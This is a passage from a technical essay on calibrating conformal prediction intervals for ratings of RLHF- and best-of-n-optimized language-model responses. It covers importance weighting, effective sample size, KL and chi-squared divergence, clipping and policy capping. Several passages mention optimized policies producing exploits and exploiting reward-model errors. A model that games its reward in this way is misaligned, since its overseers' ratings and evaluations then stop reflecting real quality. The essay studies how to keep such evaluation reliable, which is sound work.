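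The proof compares two situations that look identical without new labels. Suppose half of the new responses are confident and half are plain. In the first situation, raters give a 5 only to plain responses, and in the second they give a 5 to every response. The old labels and new texts are the same in both, so a method without new labels must return the same sets. To cover 90% of the 5s in the second situation, it must include 5 in the sets for at least 80% of the confident responses. In the first situation, none of those responses gets a 5, so including it is unnecessary. More unlabelled text does not help, because it is the same in both.

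Han and colleagues propose collecting new labels and computing a separate threshold for each class. With five possible ratings and a 90% target, the method can ensure with 95% confidence that all five thresholds are valid. It needs at least 51 responses with each rating, or 255 in total, for the thresholds to be finite. If the rarest rating makes up 5% of a random sample, the team would have to label about 1,000 responses to expect 51 with that rating. Under their bound, the team would need about 2,000 to be almost certain of getting 51.

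Finite thresholds can still be too high to be useful. The number of labels needed to estimate all K thresholds to within ε is proportional to K · log K / ε², so halving ε requires four times as many labels. In an experiment with 60 kinds of human action, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class calibration, which lacks the joint confidence guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were still 2.3 times as large.

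Marginal coverage requires far fewer new labels. With 60 old ratings and a budget of 0.1 nats, the interval in the normal example is about ±2.4, and its coverage is guaranteed only if that budget is large enough. With 60 ratings of current responses by current raters, ordinary split conformal prediction gives 90% coverage however much the labels have changed. If the ratings have become stricter but no more variable, estimating the average error on a few further ratings and subtracting it from the predictions would bring the interval back to about ±1.6.

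## Whether calibration responses resemble optimized ones enough

Even if raters never change their standards, old ratings help only if the calibration set contains responses like those the new policy produces. Likelihood ratios can correct for changes in how common each kind of response is, but not for missing ratings of responses that the reference policy almost never produced.

### How many labels are left after weighting

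After weighting, a calibration set is worth only its effective sample size. In a large set, the ratio of this number to the actual number of labels depends only on the two policies:

effective share ≈ 1 / (1 + χ²)

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (w − 1)² over responses from the reference policy, where w is the likelihood ratio of the new policy to the reference policy. It is zero if the policies agree. The average of w over the new policy's responses is 1 + χ². If that average is 10, then 1,000 labels on reference responses are about as informative as 100 labels on the new policy's responses.

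*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives reasons to take this number seriously. Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution by weighting draws from another. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error with N draws is at most 4(1 + χ²)/N. If N is much smaller than 1 + χ², the error can stay large.

The KL divergence limits the effective share. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL), an inequality that *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) cites in its work on rare events. The effective share is therefore at most exp(−KL), which is about 5% at 3 nats. The exploit example with β = 0.1 comes very close to this limit, because its KL divergence is about 3 nats and nearly all the weight falls equally on the 50 exploits among 1,000 labels. Other policies at 3 nats can have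 a much smaller effective share.

### Best-of-n sampling

Without ties, a response at score percentile F has a best-of-n ratio of n · Fⁿ⁻¹. This never exceeds n, because the system can keep a response only if it is one of the n draws. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also proves this limit. The average squared ratio over all percentiles is n²/(2n − 1), so

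effective share = (2n − 1) / n²

which is about 2/n for large n. The result agrees with the chi-squared divergence that Mroueh (2024) derives in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

| n | KL divergence, in nats | Effective labels out of 1,000 | Labels needed for a finite 90% interval at the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 438 | 36 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 121 | 144 |
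| 64 | 3.17 | 31 | 576 |
| 512 | 5.24 | 4 | 4,608 |

The last column is approximate because the calibration weights average only about 1, so their total is close to the number of labels but not exactly equal to it. A top-scored response has a weight of about n. Its interval is finite only if that weight is at most a ninth of the total, which requires about 9n labels. With 1,000 labels and n = 64, the interval is still finite, but the threshold has to cover about 96% of the calibration weight instead of 90%.

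At n = 512, the largest number of samples that Yu and colleagues used, nearly four in five intervals would be infinite. Infinite intervals always cover the label, so the finite ones could cover only slightly more than half of their labels and still meet the 90% guarantee.

Fewer effective labels also make coverage less predictable, as Tibshirani and colleagues found on the aerofoil data. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024) note the same problem in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, which extends weighting from intervals to whole predictive distributions. If an effective label is as informative as a real one, the true coverage of 90% intervals has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points at n = 16 and 5 points at n = 64.

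Ties can only raise the effective share, because they make the chi-squared formula an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the KL divergence levels off as n grows instead of following the usual formula. For language models, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) argues that the formula is nearly exact because there are many possible responses and each is very unlikely.

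### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

For the optimal KL-penalized policy, the ratio is proportional to exp(score/β) for each prompt and has no upper limit unless the scores do. Suppose that the reference policy's scores are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for every prompt. Optimization then raises the average score by some number g of standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is g²/2, and Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula for normal distributions gives 1 + χ² = exp(g²). Therefore

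effective share = exp(−g²) = exp(−2 · KL)

| KL divergence, in nats | Rise in average score, in standard deviations | Effective labels out of 1,000 | Labels needed for an effective sample size of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 368 | 270 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 135 | 740 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 18 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.000002 | 49 billion |

Each additional nat of KL divergence multiplies the number of labels needed by about 7.4. This number is much higher than for best-of-n at a similar divergence, because a few responses have very large likelihood ratios.

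The effective sample size computed from actual weights is always at least 1, even when the calibration set contains no responses that score as high as the average optimized response. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, only about one in 260,000 reference responses scores that high, so a calibration set of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and a team cannot tell from the weights how much is missing.

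Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a less pessimistic figure. They prove that, in a fairly general setting, accurate estimates require only about exp(KL) draws, which is 20 at 3 nats and 22,000 at 10, and that this many is also sufficient. The two results differ because the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, large ones. But estimates only start to work at roughly exp(KL) draws. According to *Beyond exponential tilting*, the error bound above that point shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels.

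### Small changes in long responses

Small changes in a policy can produce a divergence of 10 nats over a long response. The KL divergence between two policies' responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, a decomposition that *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses to analyse fine-tuned models. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two words with equal probability, and the new policy chooses the first 60% of the time. Each such choice adds 0.02 nats, so 50 of them add 1 nat and 500 add 10.

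Under best-of-n sampling, two responses with the same score percentile have the same density ratio, but after training the ratio also reflects incidental changes in phrasing, length and formatting.

Recent papers tend to plot the KL divergence rather than state its value, so it is hard to say how many nats current training runs use. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) compares three GRPO runs. The KL divergence rose in the run that collapsed into very short responses and stayed close to zero in the two stabilized runs. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. With a KL penalty, the largest model trained stably and used only a small KL budget. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots reward against final KL for several penalty strengths, and the relation is noisy.

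A KL curve close to zero does not guarantee that old labels are still useful, because the plot may show an average per token. GRPO usually averages its KL penalty this way, and a per-token value of 0.01 adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response. Anyone using KL divergence to judge whether old labels are still useful should report the total per response.

### Responses the reference policy could not write

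A language model that samples from its full distribution can formally write anything, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be "astronomically small". In that case, no realistic calibration set contains similar responses.

If the calibration responses came from restricted sampling, most new responses may have zero probability under that sampling method. Suppose the restriction excluded tokens with a combined probability of 1% at each step. If the team later samples from the same model without the restriction, a 500-token response has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one token that would have been excluded.

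When the relevant responses are possible but too rare, the outcome depends on the weights. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of response once in 10,000 times, and the new policy writes it 20% of the time. Each response of that kind then has a weight of 2,000, and each ordinary response has a weight of 0.8. About 90% of calibration sets with 1,000 responses contain none of that kind.

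With the true ratios, every new-style response gets an infinite interval. Ordinary responses get the usual intervals, which cover 90% of their ratings, so overall coverage is 92%. The guarantee holds, but the intervals give no information about the responses that optimization made common.

A team might instead clip every ratio at 20. The new-style responses then get finite intervals, but the threshold is based entirely on ordinary responses. If the errors on new-style responses all exceed that threshold, coverage falls to 72%, and neither the output nor the effective sample size indicates a problem.

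Clipping is a standard technique for averages. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes it as a way to limit the variance that very uneven weights cause. Tibshirani and colleagues also had to clip their random forest estimates, because the forest sometimes assigned a probability of exactly 1 to the test distribution, which implies an infinite ratio. They kept the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, and average coverage was still 91.0%. Their shift was moderate and involved only two variables, so the result is little reassurance for a policy that has moved several nats.

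Estimating the ratio can cause the same problem as deliberately clipping it. A classifier trained on few responses of the new kind may give them a weight of 20 instead of 2,000.

### Capping the policy as well as the weights

Clipping the weights is correct if the team also caps the policy's likelihood ratio at the same value, as *Conformal Policy Control* does. The clipped weights then match the capped policy's likelihood ratio up to a constant for each prompt, so the intervals are valid for the responses users see, provided the team sets the cap without using the calibration labels.

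In the normal example at 3 nats, 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of 2.5. A cap of 20 raises this to about 72. With the cap, the system has to reject about 36% of drafts, and the average score rises by 1.9 standard deviations instead of 2.4. Strengthening the KL penalty to get the same 1.9 rise would leave an effective sample size of only 27, so the cap preserves more of it here for the same gain in score.

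The cap also removes some good responses, because an excellent kind of answer that was very rare under the reference policy has as high a likelihood ratio as an equally rare exploit.

Reweighting old ratings requires that the safe policy could have produced the optimized policy's responses. Mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimized one, as in *Conformal Policy Control*, only ensures that the optimized policy can still produce the old responses, so it does not make up for missing labels.

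### Labelling some of the new responses

Mixing helps more when the team does it during calibration. For each calibration prompt, the team could let the optimized policy write the response with probability 10% and the reference policy write it otherwise. The calibration responses then come from a known mixture, and the correct weight is

w / (0.9 + 0.1w)

which can never exceed 10. With 1,000 labels, about 100 of them for new responses, the effective sample sizes in the normal example are:

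| KL divergence, in nats | All labels from the reference policy | 10% of labels from the optimized policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 340 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 165 |
| 10 | 0.000002 | 105 |

The new labels alone would provide an effective sample size of 100. The 900 old labels add a lot at 1 nat but almost nothing at 10 nats. The team must keep the new labels out of training and can collect them only after it has the optimized policy.

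A team that wants intervals before the first human sees the new policy's responses can label responses from intermediate policies instead. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes two general options: increasing the sample size or reducing the divergence through intermediate steps. In the normal example, KL grows with the square of the rise in score, so dividing the rise into six equal steps reduces the divergence per step from 10 nats to 0.28. An effective sample size of 100 at each step then takes about 174 labels, or roughly 1,050 in total, compared with 49 billion for a single step.

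These savings assume that every step moves the policy in the same direction and changes only the scores. Incidental changes in wording would mean each step needs more labels. The approach also requires human labelling between updates. If the team only needs intervals for the final policy and can safely collect its responses, labelling 100 of them takes less labelling than any of these approaches.

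### Stopping earlier

The simplest remedy is to optimize less, but this limits what training can achieve. Mroueh proves that if the reference policy's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average score can rise by at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations, or about 1.4 when the KL divergence is one nat. *GRPO-λ* (2025) argues that too strong a KL penalty may limit exploration, and that a higher but stable KL divergence may improve learning.

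Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence the reward model's training data can support. In their theory, the useful KL budget grows roughly like log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond this budget, the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors. They tested the scaling law with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

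The largest data set had 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. The useful budget is roughly 5.7 nats if each comparison is informative only about its own prompt, and 12.6 nats if it is informative about every prompt. These figures are rough because the theory describes growth rates rather than exact limits.

The divergence that reweighting can handle also grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, but more slowly. In the normal example, N calibration ratings provide an effective sample size of at least 100 as long as the divergence is at most ½ · log(N/100). That limit is 1.15 nats for 1,000 ratings and 4.0 nats for 300,000, which is as many ratings as there were comparisons. A team that used its full optimization budget would therefore still need ratings of newer responses, even with 300,000 ratings.
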